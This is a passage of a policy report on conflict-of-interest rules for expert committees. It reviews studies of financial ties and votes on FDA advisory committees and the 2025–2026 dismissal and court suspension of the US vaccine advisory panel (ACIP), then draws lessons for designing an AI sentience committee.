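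The change was smaller than it sounded, because industry representatives already had no vote and the law still requires them on some committees. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, Genevieve Kanter, who studies the FDA's conflict rules at the University of Southern California, guessed that the agency might remove them only from committees that existed before the 1997 law. One expert called the policy "an announcement of nothing" in Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts* (2025). Another researcher feared that the FDA would use the policy to bring in less qualified people who agreed with the Trump administration.

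The FDA has begun to seek advice outside the advisory committee system. It held five "expert panels" in 2025 and scheduled another for February 2026. Officials told GAO that these panels are not advisory committees and don't fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires 15 days' notice, public meeting materials and a period for open comment. The agency announced the early panels only days ahead, according to the National Center for Health Research.

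One FDA expert panel discussed a warning on hormone drugs for menopause. Most of its doctors prescribed the drugs or were involved in a drug industry campaign against the warning, according to WTTW News' *FDA’s New Expert Panels Are Rife With Financial Conflicts and Fringe Views* (2025). Nearly 80 researchers complained about a "two-hour meeting of hormone proponents" and asked for a proper advisory committee. The FDA later announced it would remove the warning. The FDA had chosen a group that mostly favoured one side, without the usual checks, although doctors who prescribe a drug may know a lot about it and the panel may have reached the right answer.

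Makary has defended the expert panels as quicker and livelier than advisory committees, which he called bureaucratic, expensive and often conflicted. He said panelists should state any conflict they have, according to Inside Health Policy's *FDA To Proceed With ‘Expert Panels’ Amid HRT Conflict Concerns*. Kanter told RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, that the FDA would be more vulnerable to a lawsuit if it asked a panel to deliberate as a group. She thought a suit was unlikely because few people would gain enough from winning one.

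A government could bypass an AI sentience committee in the same way. Strict conflict rules for the committee would achieve little if a minister could ask an informal panel the same question. The law that created the committee could require ministers to consult it before acting on such a panel's advice.

### Conflicts among public speakers

Members of the public can speak at FDA committee meetings, and the agency encourages them to disclose conflicts but can't require it. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* covers 1,481 testimonies from 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. In 43% of the testimonies, the speaker disclosed a conflict, usually a payment from a drug company to the speaker or their organisation. The true share may be higher because disclosure is voluntary.

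Of all speakers, 82% supported approval, and those who disclosed a conflict were 11% more likely to support it than those who didn't. Support reached 99% among patients who had taken the drug and their relatives. People whom a drug has helped have a good reason to travel to a meeting about it, and a company has a good reason to pay for their journey, so these figures don't mean that the companies had bought the speakers' opinions. The researchers did not test whether the testimony affected any committee's vote, which is a separate question from whether members' own ties affect their votes.

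A public hearing on AI sentience could have the same problem. Users attached to a chatbot would be more likely to turn up than people who hardly think about it, and a developer could help them attend. The committee could require speakers to say who paid for their travel and whether a company asked them to come. It should also avoid treating the number of speakers on each side as a measure of public opinion.

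### If only a few dozen people know the subject

An FDA advisory committee of 29 can lose one member and still have a good discussion. A committee on AI sentience would be smaller and have few possible replacements. Some parts of the FDA's procedure would still work well for it.

Disclosure before each meeting can work in a field of any size. It might work better in a small one, because the secretariat could check every member's form against her published papers, acknowledgements and employer's website. The form should ask directly about non-profits and their donors. Otherwise, a member could truthfully report that she had no money from developers while helping to run a group that did.

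Section 208 would be a poor model for deciding who must leave an AI sentience committee. A finding about a type of chatbot would probably count as a particular matter, because it would affect an identifiable class of companies. A member could then have a conflict because another department of her university had a research contract with one of those companies. A general debate about whether any computer could feel might not count at all, even though its outcome could matter more to developers. A better rule would exclude members with a direct personal stake and require the rest to disclose their universities' ties to developers.

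The test that weighs a member's conflict against the need for her would also be weak on an AI sentience committee. If only 30 or 40 people understand the subject, officials can say that the committee needs almost any one of them. The Institute of Medicine observed in 1992 that the FDA's decision to seek a waiver seemed "almost automatic" for members with few conflicts. An appointing authority could grant a waiver only if the member is hard to replace and her interest is also small. Officials could publish a short account of whom else they had considered.

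Non-voting waivers would suit people who fail that stricter test. At the 1991 breast implant meeting, the FDA let three plastic surgeons join the discussion but not vote, because their professional society had raised about $4 million from its members to counter bad publicity about implants. An AI committee could give the same waiver to a scientist with a large developer grant. If half the members had such waivers, a very small group would make the decision, so the committee would still need to appoint enough people without large conflicts.

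The permanent industry seat is harder to copy. The FDA can pick a representative from a drug company that isn't directly affected by the topic of the meeting. An AI committee often couldn't, because many of its findings would affect every large developer. A single seat would also give one developer regular access to the committee that its rivals lacked. Guest speakers would avoid both problems. The committee could invite researchers from several developers to the meetings where it needed them, require them to declare their interests, and have them leave before it deliberated.

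## US drug advisory committees: did financial ties change votes?

The FDA screens its advisers because a financial tie might change how they vote. Researchers can check whether such ties do, because transcripts of the drug committees' meetings show how each member voted and which interests members had declared. An AI sentience committee would take years to build a similar record.

### The first count

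Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At least one voter declared a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, and at 22% of them, more than half of the committee's regular members did. Officials recused only about 1% of members.

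To study votes, the researchers needed meetings with a yes-or-no question about a particular product, and 76 qualified. They took one question from each and noted which voters had a tie to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) or to one of its competitors. They ran six tests:

- Two looked at whether committees with a larger share of tied members voted for more drugs, and found no relationship.
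- Two removed the tied members' votes and recounted.
- Two compared tied members with untied colleagues at the same meeting.

The study's best-known result, from the recount, is that removing the tied members would not have changed any outcome. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Some of this apparent bias is arithmetic. Removing three members at random from a committee that voted 10 to 2 for a drug reduces the margin from eight to an average of six, because most members voted yes.

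Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than colleagues without ties to vote for the drug, although approval would presumably help a rival of the company that paid them. Members with ties to the sponsor seemed less likely to vote for it, but that estimate is based on only 11 meetings and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Lurie and his co-authors suggested three possible explanations: their study included too few meetings with sponsor ties, the FDA may have screened out sponsor ties more strictly, or a tie to any drug company may be a sign that someone thinks well of the industry in general.

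They also overstated one finding. Members with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug, but the researchers described this as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour it. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, a member with a tie would have a 55% chance, which usually makes much less difference to the committee's decision. Lurie called the relationship "small" when he testified to the FDA for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024).

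### The FDA's objection and a larger sample

The FDA did not dispute the calculations but objected that Lurie's team had counted every yes vote as a vote for the industry's interests. A member with shares in a competitor may gain if the committee rejects the drug, so by this reasoning the members tied to competitors had voted against their own interests.

The agency then paid Eastern Research Group, the consulting firm it had earlier hired to study members' expertise, to repeat the first study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added committees on medical devices and on biological products such as vaccines, and extended the period to March 2008. It covered 172 meetings with usable votes, including 74 from the first study.

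The table shows how likely members with financial ties were to vote for the product, relative to members without ties. A value of 1 means no difference. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible true values.

| Tie to | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| Competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
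| Either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

With more meetings, every estimate moved closer to 1, and all three new ranges include 1. A separate simulation still found a difference for members with ties to competitors. They cast 95 votes for the products under review, compared with about 82 predicted from the votes of colleagues without ties.

This time the recount changed the outcome at 7 of the 139 meetings where someone had a financial tie. Four results would have become tied votes, two tied votes would have been broken, and only one result would have reversed. That was a 9 to 6 vote in May 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for young children with no history of wheezing. For the result to reverse, at least four of the nine supporters must have had financial ties. The breakdown by type suggests that these ties were to the maker's competitors,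 in which case the FDA could argue that even here members had voted against their own interests.

The consultants were working for the agency whose rules were in question, but they disclosed the limits of their method. It gave a small consulting fee the same weight as a large shareholding, and a member's personal income the same weight as a university contract she had nothing to do with. It left out 69 device meetings where the main vote was on approval with conditions, and it counted anyone with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor in both groups.

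### Members tied only to the sponsor

Genevieve Kanter, who later doubted that the FDA's 2025 policy would change much, separated these overlapping groups in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), published under the name Pham-Kanter. The paper used a much larger dataset, covering 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 drug committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

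Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that members with financial ties voted for the sponsor to the odds for members without ties. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 |
| Seat on the sponsor's advisory board, and no competitor's | 4.97 |

Committee members who sat on the sponsor's advisory board, a group of outside experts who advise the drug company, had by far the strongest lean towards the sponsor in their votes. The votes of members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not clearly differ from those of members with no ties.

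According to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), members who owned part of the sponsor or were its paid speakers, and had no such tie to a competitor, were also more likely to vote for the sponsor. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and a competitor were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties.

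The two earlier studies could easily have missed this. If members tied only to the sponsor tend to favour it and members with ties on both sides don't, combining the two groups makes the tendency look weaker. Both studies also had few meetings where members had ties to the sponsor.

Pham-Kanter's 15,739 votes are also less informative than the same number of independent votes would be, because each member cast about 11 of them on average and everyone at a meeting hears the same evidence. The odds ratio of 4.97 for advisory board ties probably comes from a small group, since only 13% of participants at a typical meeting had any tie, and seats on company advisory boards or steering committees made up about 14% of ties, according to The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). The true odds ratio could be well below 4.97, or above it.

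It's also unclear whether the tie makes members favor the company, since a company has good reason to invite doctors who already like its drug onto its board. Hospitality does seem to influence doctors in other settings. The New York Times describes a study of doctors who went on two expenses-paid trips to hear about new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said such invitations wouldn't affect them, but their prescriptions of the drugs nearly tripled.

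The remedy depends on the cause of the lean. If money produces it, selling the shares or waiting out a cooling-off period should reduce it. But if the lean came before the money, a member who resigns from a developer's advisory board will probably still have it when she joins the sentience committee, and it would be more useful to appoint someone who disagrees with her.

### From an odds ratio to extra votes

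An odds ratio of 4.97 means that a member's odds of voting yes are about five times as high, not that the member is five times as likely to vote yes. The odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote, so we need a starting rate to convert the ratio into a probability. The New York Times reported that members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor. The rate for members without ties should be close to that, because most members have no ties.

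1. A 52% chance gives odds of 0.52 ÷ 0.48 = 1.083.
2. Multiplying by 4.97 gives odds of 5.38 for a member of the sponsor's advisory board.
3. Converting back gives 5.38 ÷ 6.38 = 0.843, or a chance of about 84%.

The newspaper also reports 84% for these members. The same calculation converts the ratio of 1.49 to a chance of about 62%. This is consistent with the gap of about 10 percentage points that Kanter later described at a conference, according to AJMC.

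Replacing an untied member with someone on the sponsor's advisory board therefore adds about a third of a vote (0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32). On a committee of twelve, the effect looks like this:

| Members on the sponsor's board | Expected votes for the drug | Extra votes | Chance of at least seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | – | 44% |
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.3 | 52% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 75% |

The last column assumes that members vote independently and that each member without financial ties has a 52% chance of voting yes, as if the vote on every drug were close.

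### Why so few outcomes changed

In 2006, Lurie's team found no meeting where removing the members with financial ties would have changed the result, although four members who raise the chance of a majority from 44% to 75% should sometimes change it. One reason is that few committees had four such members. At the typical rate of 13%, a committee of twelve would have one or two people with any tie, and most of those would not be on the sponsor's board.

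Close votes were also less common than assumed in the table. In the first study, 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous. An average of 52% can occur when nearly everyone supports the strong drugs and rejects the weak ones.

Suppose untied members have a 90% chance of voting for a strong drug and a 14% chance of voting for a weak one, which still averages 52%. Now suppose four of the committee's twelve members sit on the sponsor's advisory board. Each of them has a 45% chance of voting for the weak drug instead of 14%, which raises its expected total from 1.7 votes to 2.9. Although the bias in those four members is large, the weak drug would still win a majority of seven or more votes less than 1% of the time. The strong drug's expected total rises from 10.8 to 11.1, but the committee would almost certainly have supported it anyway.

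So individual members can be strongly biased without changing many decisions. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on research that argued conflicts had little practical effect on outcomes. That may be true of most meetings but not the most contested ones.

In 2005 an FDA committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie's team cite this meeting, but it isn't in their sample because it happened after their study period. They would have excluded it anyway because the FDA did not class it as a meeting about a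 specific product.

An AI sentience committee would probably have more close votes than a drug committee. Drug advisers can look at clinical trial results, which are sometimes clear enough to persuade everyone, but experts on AI sentience disagree about what would count as evidence. Four members who lean the same way could decide a close vote.

### Whether ties to several developers are safer

A vote for a drug usually helps one company against its rivals, whereas a finding that ordinary chatbots are sentience candidates could burden every AI developer at once. A committee member with money from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic might then have three reasons to resist that finding. Pham-Kanter's results therefore don't show that a scientist with grants from several developers is a safer appointment than one with a grant from a single company.

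Suppose two members of the committee of twelve sit on the sponsor's board and two sit on a rival's, and the rival's pair lean as strongly against the drug as the sponsor's pair lean for it. The expected total is then 6.2 votes, the same as with no ties. If all four lean the same way, as they might when a finding threatens every company, they move the expected total by 1.3 votes.

However, the drug studies give little support to the idea that opposing interests cancel out. If they did, members tied only to competitors should vote against the sponsor's drug. The first two studies found that members with competitor ties were, if anything, more likely to vote for it, and Pham-Kanter detected no bias among such members. She offers two other explanations, reported by Relias Media. People with several clients may depend less on any one of them, or they may be a different kind of person from those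 who work with a single firm.

The first explanation would probably apply less well to AI. A doctor who advises five drug companies can annoy one and still work for the other four, but if a scientist advises five AI developers, a single finding could annoy all five. The second explanation might still apply, since experts whom every company wants to hire may care more about their reputation for good judgement than about any particular fee. Nobody has tested this on AI researchers, so it would be a weak basis for an exemption.

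Lurie's idea about a favourable attitude to industry is more worrying for AI. People who work with any developer may come to assume, for example, that AI systems are obviously just products, and may vote accordingly whichever company pays them. The FDA's objection to counting every yes vote as pro-industry would also be much weaker, because competing developers could all want the same answer. The COX-2 meeting is the closest drug example, since it covered a whole class of drugs and the gap between members with and without ties was 37 percentage points. But it is only one meeting, and people noticed it because the gap was so large.

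Financial ties could sway votes less on an AI committee, because a drug's sponsor wants approval, while a member might not know which answer about sentience would please a developer. But some questions would concern a single developer. If the committee had to decide whether Anthropic's training makes Claude's statements about its own feelings worthless as evidence, a member who advised only Anthropic would be in much the same position as a doctor on a sponsor's board, and Pham-Kanter's results would apply fairly directly.

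An appointing authority could still learn from the differences between kinds of tie. A seat on a developer's advisory board deserves more suspicion than a research grant to a member's university, but a rule that only counted ties would treat them the same. Kanter told Relias Media that such a tally would "lose some good along with the bad". On the disclosure form, members of AI committees should also state the total share of their income that comes from developers, because someone who gets 5% from each of six companies depends more on the industry than someone who gets 10% from one.

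### Payments after the vote

The voting studies looked at ties that members had already declared, but a company can also pay an adviser later. Science (2018) traced payments to 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 66 of the physicians later received money from drug companies.

The total of 66 is less striking given that 94% of American physicians had some financial relationship with industry, often no more than a gift, according to 2007 research cited by The New York Times. The large payments are harder to dismiss. *FDA advisory committees filled with ‘pay-later conflicts of interest’* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 40 of the 107 received more than $10,000 in later earnings or research support from makers of drugs they had voted to approve, and that seven of them received more than $1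 million. *Study finds FDA dermatology advisors receive payments following drug approvals* (Medical Xpress, 2019) describes the same pattern among advisers on skin drugs.

These payments don't prove that anyone sold a vote. A company that needs an expert on its new drug has few candidates, and someone who studied the trial results for the FDA is an obvious one. The company is also likely to prefer people who thought the drug worked. To show that the prospect of money changed votes, a researcher would have to know what members expected when they voted, which payment records don't record.

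An AI sentience committee could at least make such payments visible by requiring members to keep declaring income from developers for several years after they leave, and by publishing the declarations alongside their votes. The committee's staff should also declare this income. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study in which 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs later worked for or advised drug companies.

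### What the votes leave out

All the voting studies depend on what members disclosed. In February 2024 an FDA panel reviewed TriClip, a heart device made by Abbott. Fortune (2024) found records of company payments to panel members that no one had disclosed at the meeting, although nothing in the records linked the payments to the device. A researcher who used only the disclosures would count these members as having no ties, which would put people with ties in the comparison group and make any bias look smaller.

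The statements the researchers used mostly cover interests that needed a waiver, so the comparison group could also include members whose ties created only an appearance of conflict, such as a member whose close colleague worked for the sponsor.

The studies can't show what would happen without conflict rules either, because the FDA had already removed the members with the most serious conflicts. The FDA doesn't screen members of the public who speak at meetings. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review from 2026, found mixed evidence on members' votes, but found that speakers with financial ties were consistently more favourable to the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Screening may explain some of the difference between members and speakers, but companies bringing their supporters to meetings may also contribute.

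A member with financial ties can also influence a decision by persuading colleagues. If she convinces the whole committee, the vote is unanimous and she looks no more biased than anyone else. The first two studies left unanimous votes out of their comparisons between colleagues, so they couldn't have detected this. Ackerley's team looked at transcripts and saw no sign that members tied to competitors were talking the others into unanimous votes. Their tests of whole committees also found no clear effect, but those tests could easily miss persuasion at a few meetings.

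The wording of the question matters too. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that, across 409 meetings, 88% of the FDA's actions matched its committees' votes. It also found that the wording of voting questions varied and might sway the result. On a sentience committee, many members could agree both that a system has a realistic possibility of sentience and that nobody has shown it to be sentient. A member who persuaded the chair to put only the second claim to a vote could protect developers without casting a biased vote.

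A favourable vote from a member with industry ties isn't necessarily a mistake, since such members may know more about the drug. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) uses a statistical model to separate members' skill from their bias. Later evidence about a drug's safety can help distinguish the two because it may show who was right, but there may never be comparable evidence about whether an AI system suffers.

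A sentience committee would also find it hard to check its members for bias. At 34 meetings of the FDA's committee on gastrointestinal drugs, members with financial ties cast only 74 of 476 votes (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021, *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*). Suppose a sentience committee had four members with ties and eight without, and voted once per report, at the UK Animal Sentience Committee's pace of about three reports a year. By a standard sample-size calculation, it would need about 20 years to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between the two groups' votes. Publishing each member's votes would let researchers combine them with those of similar committees in other countries, but a committee that worked by consensus would have no votes to publish.

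## US vaccine and environmental panels: conflict rules used to replace experts

Researchers have struggled to show that conflicts of interest change many drug committee decisions. But an appointing authority can quickly change a committee by accusing its members of conflicts and replacing them. In the United States, a health secretary has done this by citing members' ties to industry, and the head of an environmental agency by objecting to members' grants from the agency itself.

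### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on which vaccines Americans should have and when. Most private health insurers must cover the full cost of the vaccines ACIP recommends.

In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on vaccines. In *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (2025), Kennedy said the purpose was to avoid conflicts of interest. He wrote that the committee was "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest" and had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines, according to ASCP's *Kennedy Removes Every Member Of Committee That Advises CDC On Vaccines* (2025). In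 a press release from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), he said a "clean sweep" was necessary. The release did not identify a conflict in any of the dismissed members, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*.

Kennedy had a second reason to replace the vaccine panel's members, which did not depend on whether any of them had taken money from a drug company. Good Morning America reports that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the Trump administration would have had to wait until 2028 to choose a majority.

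As evidence of widespread conflicts, Kennedy cited a 2009 report by his department's inspector general, which found omissions in 97% of disclosure forms. The forms dated from 2007 and came from advisers on many CDC committees, and an incomplete form doesn't show that the adviser had a conflict.

However, Genevieve Kanter, who also studied votes on the drug committees, reported with colleagues in the medical journal JAMA in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. On a 17-member committee, 5% is less than one person. The figures depend on what members disclosed, so the true share could be higher. But members with a declared conflict already had to abstain from votes it affected, and Kennedy could have tightened that rule without dismissing anyone.

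A week after their dismissal, the 17 former members wrote in JAMA that the government had given no clear rationale and that the committee had lost its institutional knowledge.

### Choosing the replacements

Kennedy announced the first new members two days after the dismissals and appointed more in September 2025 and January 2026. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the new committee in court, and the case went to Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts.

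In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Murphy (2026) compared the new appointments with the committee's usual process, which took about two years. Under that process, the CDC invited nominations from 30 partner organisations, professional societies and academic centres. Applicants sent letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest and ethics forms, and a steering committee reviewed them in depth.

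Murphy found that, even on the most generous reading of the evidence, Kennedy's process took less than four months and involved "some limited outreach". The department published no official call for nominations. Murphy concluded that it had done none of the rigorous screening that ACIP had relied on for decades. That screening included conflict-of-interest forms, and conflicts were the supposed reason for replacing the experts.

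He then looked at the qualifications of the 15 people on the committee in March 2026.

| Murphy's provisional assessment | Members |
|---|---|
| Meaningful experience with vaccines | 6 |
| Some arguably relevant experience, but not enough to count as expertise | 3 |
| No relevant vaccine experience in the evidence before him | 6 |

The first row includes two people Kennedy appointed in late February. The medical groups had not challenged them, so Murphy assumed they were qualified.

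Some of the people he judged to fall short were accomplished scientists. Catherine Stein, an epidemiologist with 115 publications, had worked mainly on tuberculosis and other infectious diseases. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at MIT, had published two papers on vaccines, both within months of his appointment. Robert Malone had worked on the technology behind mRNA vaccines, but that work dated from the 1980s and 1990s.

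According to tdefender in *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, Levi objected that Judge Murphy was not qualified to assess the members' qualifications. Murphy had avoided part of this problem by using the government's own standard, the ACIP charter that Kennedy had signed. It requires members to know about immunisation and public health, or to have expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. Murphy still had to decide how much experience counts as expertise, and Levi's case shows that people could reasonably disagree about that.

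The government also made the assessment harder than necessary by relying on the short biographies on ACIP's website. Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show that some members had more relevant experience. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who thinks the former members cared too little about vaccine safety, complains in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the government could have submitted full CVs but didn't.

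### What fair balance means

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most outside committees that advise the US executive branch. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in relation to the committee's work. It also requires safeguards to prevent special interests and the appointing authority from inappropriately influencing the committee's advice.

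The medical groups argued that the new committee failed both requirements because most of its members lacked the necessary expertise and most shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines. On 16 March 2026, Murphy found that the groups were likely to win on the balance requirement, so he did not rule on influence. He reasoned that a committee of people without vaccine expertise can't represent the range of views among vaccine experts.

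So the ruling rests mainly on qualifications and process. It would be less help against a minister who filled an AI sentience committee with excellent consciousness scientists who all thought machine sentience impossible. A challenger would have to persuade a judge that belief in possible machine sentience is a point of view the committee needs. That kind of argument can work when a whole side is obviously missing. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing was not fairly balanced because all its members came from law enforcement.

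The medical groups wanted Murphy to stop the committee from meeting. The government said that if he found an imbalance, he should suspend only enough members to correct it. Murphy refused to pick which members to suspend, because that would in effect have meant choosing the committee himself. He suspended all 13 members the groups had challenged and every vote the new committee had taken.

Four of those 13 appeared to have meaningful vaccine experience. They lost their seats because Murphy thought the whole selection process was tainted. He did not bring back the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed.

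### A committee that cannot meet

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer Matthew Zorn asked the appeals court in Boston to lift the order so that Kennedy could "reconstitute the committee and get it back to work" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. Barron also found it hard to tell what harm the suspension was meant to prevent.

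The court had apparently not ruled by mid-November. Even if the government wins, the committee's earlier votes will stay suspended, because the government didn't appeal that part of the order.

Malone News' *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate*, a newsletter by one of the suspended members, argues that a judge should not undo appointments by an administration that voters elected to change health policy. Elections do give an administration a strong claim to set policy. But Congress has also passed laws about who may advise the administration, and Kennedy could have asked Congress to change those laws.

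ACIP last met in December 2025. Since then, the US has approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. ACIP had not recommended it, so private insurers did not have to cover it, and some patients paid for it themselves, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

A court can stop a badly chosen committee from voting but can't easily replace it with a good one. Each side can blame the other for the delay. Zorn said the government expected a new lawsuit over any committee that Kennedy appointed. Siri replied that the department could have appointed new members at any time. The department called for nominations on 30 October, more than seven months after the ruling, and the next meeting is due in February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*.

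### The environmental agency and its own grants

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred holders of its research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He argued that scientists who depended on EPA money could not advise the agency independently. The EPA said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years.

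Pruitt's worry about grants was reasonable, because a scientist can depend on an agency's money as much as on a company's. But the $77 million was a poor measure of that dependence, since most of it was probably not the members' own income. Pruitt also exempted state, tribal and local government bodies that received EPA grants. He did not bar employees of the companies that the agency regulates, so a toxicologist whose whole salary came from a chemical company could serve, while a professor with one EPA grant could not.

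The grant rule made academics choose between their grants and their committee seats. Robyn Wilson, a professor at Ohio State University, kept her grant and lost her seat on the Science Advisory Board. Elizabeth Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, gave up her part in a grant to stay on the committee that advises on air pollution. In 2019 GAO reported that the share of members from universities had fallen by more than 20 percentage points on some EPA committees. The rule probably contributed, but it can't explain the whole fall because Pruitt also chose the new members.

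Courts ruled against the EPA three times in early 2020:

- In February a federal judge in New York found that the agency had not properly explained why it had changed its policy. She struck down the ban on grant holders in April.
- In March the appeals court in Boston allowed a challenge from the Union of Concerned Scientists to go ahead. It held that judges could enforce the requirements of fair balance and freedom from inappropriate influence.
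- In April the appeals court in Washington found the directive unlawful because the EPA had not explained its break with ethics rules that let grant holders serve.

The EPA did not appeal the New York decision and dropped the ban that June. The two courts that struck down the policy objected that the agency had not explained it, and no court held that an agency may never exclude people it funds. An agency that gave good reasons and addressed its earlier position might therefore be able to adopt a similar rule.

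### How far courts will enforce balance

American judges disagree about whether they can enforce fair balance. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to judge the balance of a group of trade committees because it thought the law gave no usable standard. The Boston court took the opposite view in the EPA case but left agencies wide discretion. Murphy quotes its remark that an agency can strike "different balances" in a committee's membership.

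A committee's own documents can help fill the gap. Murphy relied on ACIP's charter and on its membership balance plan, which described the expertise the committee needed and how the CDC should recruit it. The rule that required agencies to write such plans ended in December 2025, so a new committee might not have one. The law behind the UK's Animal Sentience Committee would give a judge even less to rely on.

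The American Act also covers only bodies that give advice. In 2025 the Supreme Court noted that the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends health checks and treatments, had stopped being an advisory committee in 2010, when Congress made its recommendations binding. In *Scheduling Order*, Murphy (2026) asked both sides whether the same reasoning applied to ACIP. According to *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the medical groups said it didn't, because the CDC's director must adopt ACIP's recommendations before they determine insurance coverage. Both sides accepted that the Act covered ACIP. But if Congress gave an AI sentience committee the power to grant or refuse licences, the committee might lose the protection of the fair-balance rule, even though its membership would then matter most.

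Kennedy later appointed eight people to the Preventive Services Task Force. Cronin reports in *Half of Kennedy's Appointees to Panel Can Keep Drug Stocks* that four of them received waivers to keep shares in drug or health companies, including Pfizer and Merck. The article is an AI-assisted summary of a New York Times report, so its details need checking. If they are correct, Kennedy accepted specific conflicts of interest on this panel after dismissing another panel over conflicts he did not identify.

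The Act gives members little protection from removal. Under US law, an official who can appoint someone can usually also dismiss them, unless Congress has said otherwise. In March 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator used this power to dismiss everyone on the agency's two best-known science committees, many of whom the Trump administration had chosen. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the EPA dismissed their successors.

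### Two funding rules for an AI committee

A government could influence an AI sentience committee by choosing which kinds of funding count as a conflict of interest. It could bar people with public or charitable funding, as the EPA partly did, or people with money from developers. Either rule would look neutral because neither mentions opinions.

| Candidate | Ban on public and charitable funding | Ban on developer money |
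|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI developer | Can serve | Excluded |
| Academic with a government grant | Excluded | Can serve |
| Academic with a developer's grant | Can serve | Excluded |
| Researcher at a non-profit that charities fund | Excluded | Can serve |
| Academic with both kinds of grant | Excluded | Excluded |

A minister who wanted to attract investment from AI companies might prefer the first rule, and might argue that academics depend on the state for grants, or that philanthropic funds such as Longview's Digital Sentience Fund support people who already take AI welfare seriously. Both points have some truth. But universities and non-profits employ most of the independent experts, so under this rule developers' staff would make up a much larger share of the candidates.

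The second rule is better justified, because developers have a financial stake in the answer. But it could tilt the committee in either direction. It could exclude the researchers who wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. A minister who hoped for a finding of sentience could also use it to remove sceptics at Microsoft and describe this as protection against industry, while researchers whose charitable funders worry about AI suffering could stay.

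Before adopting a funding rule, the appointing authority could test it on a list of plausible candidates and publish the results. If the rule would remove nearly everyone with one view, or nearly everyone from universities, the authority should have to explain why a narrower rule wouldn't work. A narrower rule could let a member with a grant from the technology ministry take part in all the committee's work except discussions of that grant programme.

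The rule should also be harder to use against current members. The law could let a minister remove a member for a conflict only after identifying it in writing and giving her a reasonable chance to end it. If recusal would solve the problem, she should keep her seat. Any stricter rule could apply only to future appointments, so that a minister couldn't clear out a committee in a single day by rewriting the rules.

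Staggered terms would reduce a new government's temptation to dismiss members. If a committee had twelve members serving four-year terms, with three terms ending each year, a new government would fill six seats in its first two years and could appoint a majority in its third. ACIP's terms were not staggered this way in 2025, because 13 of its 17 members had joined in 2024.

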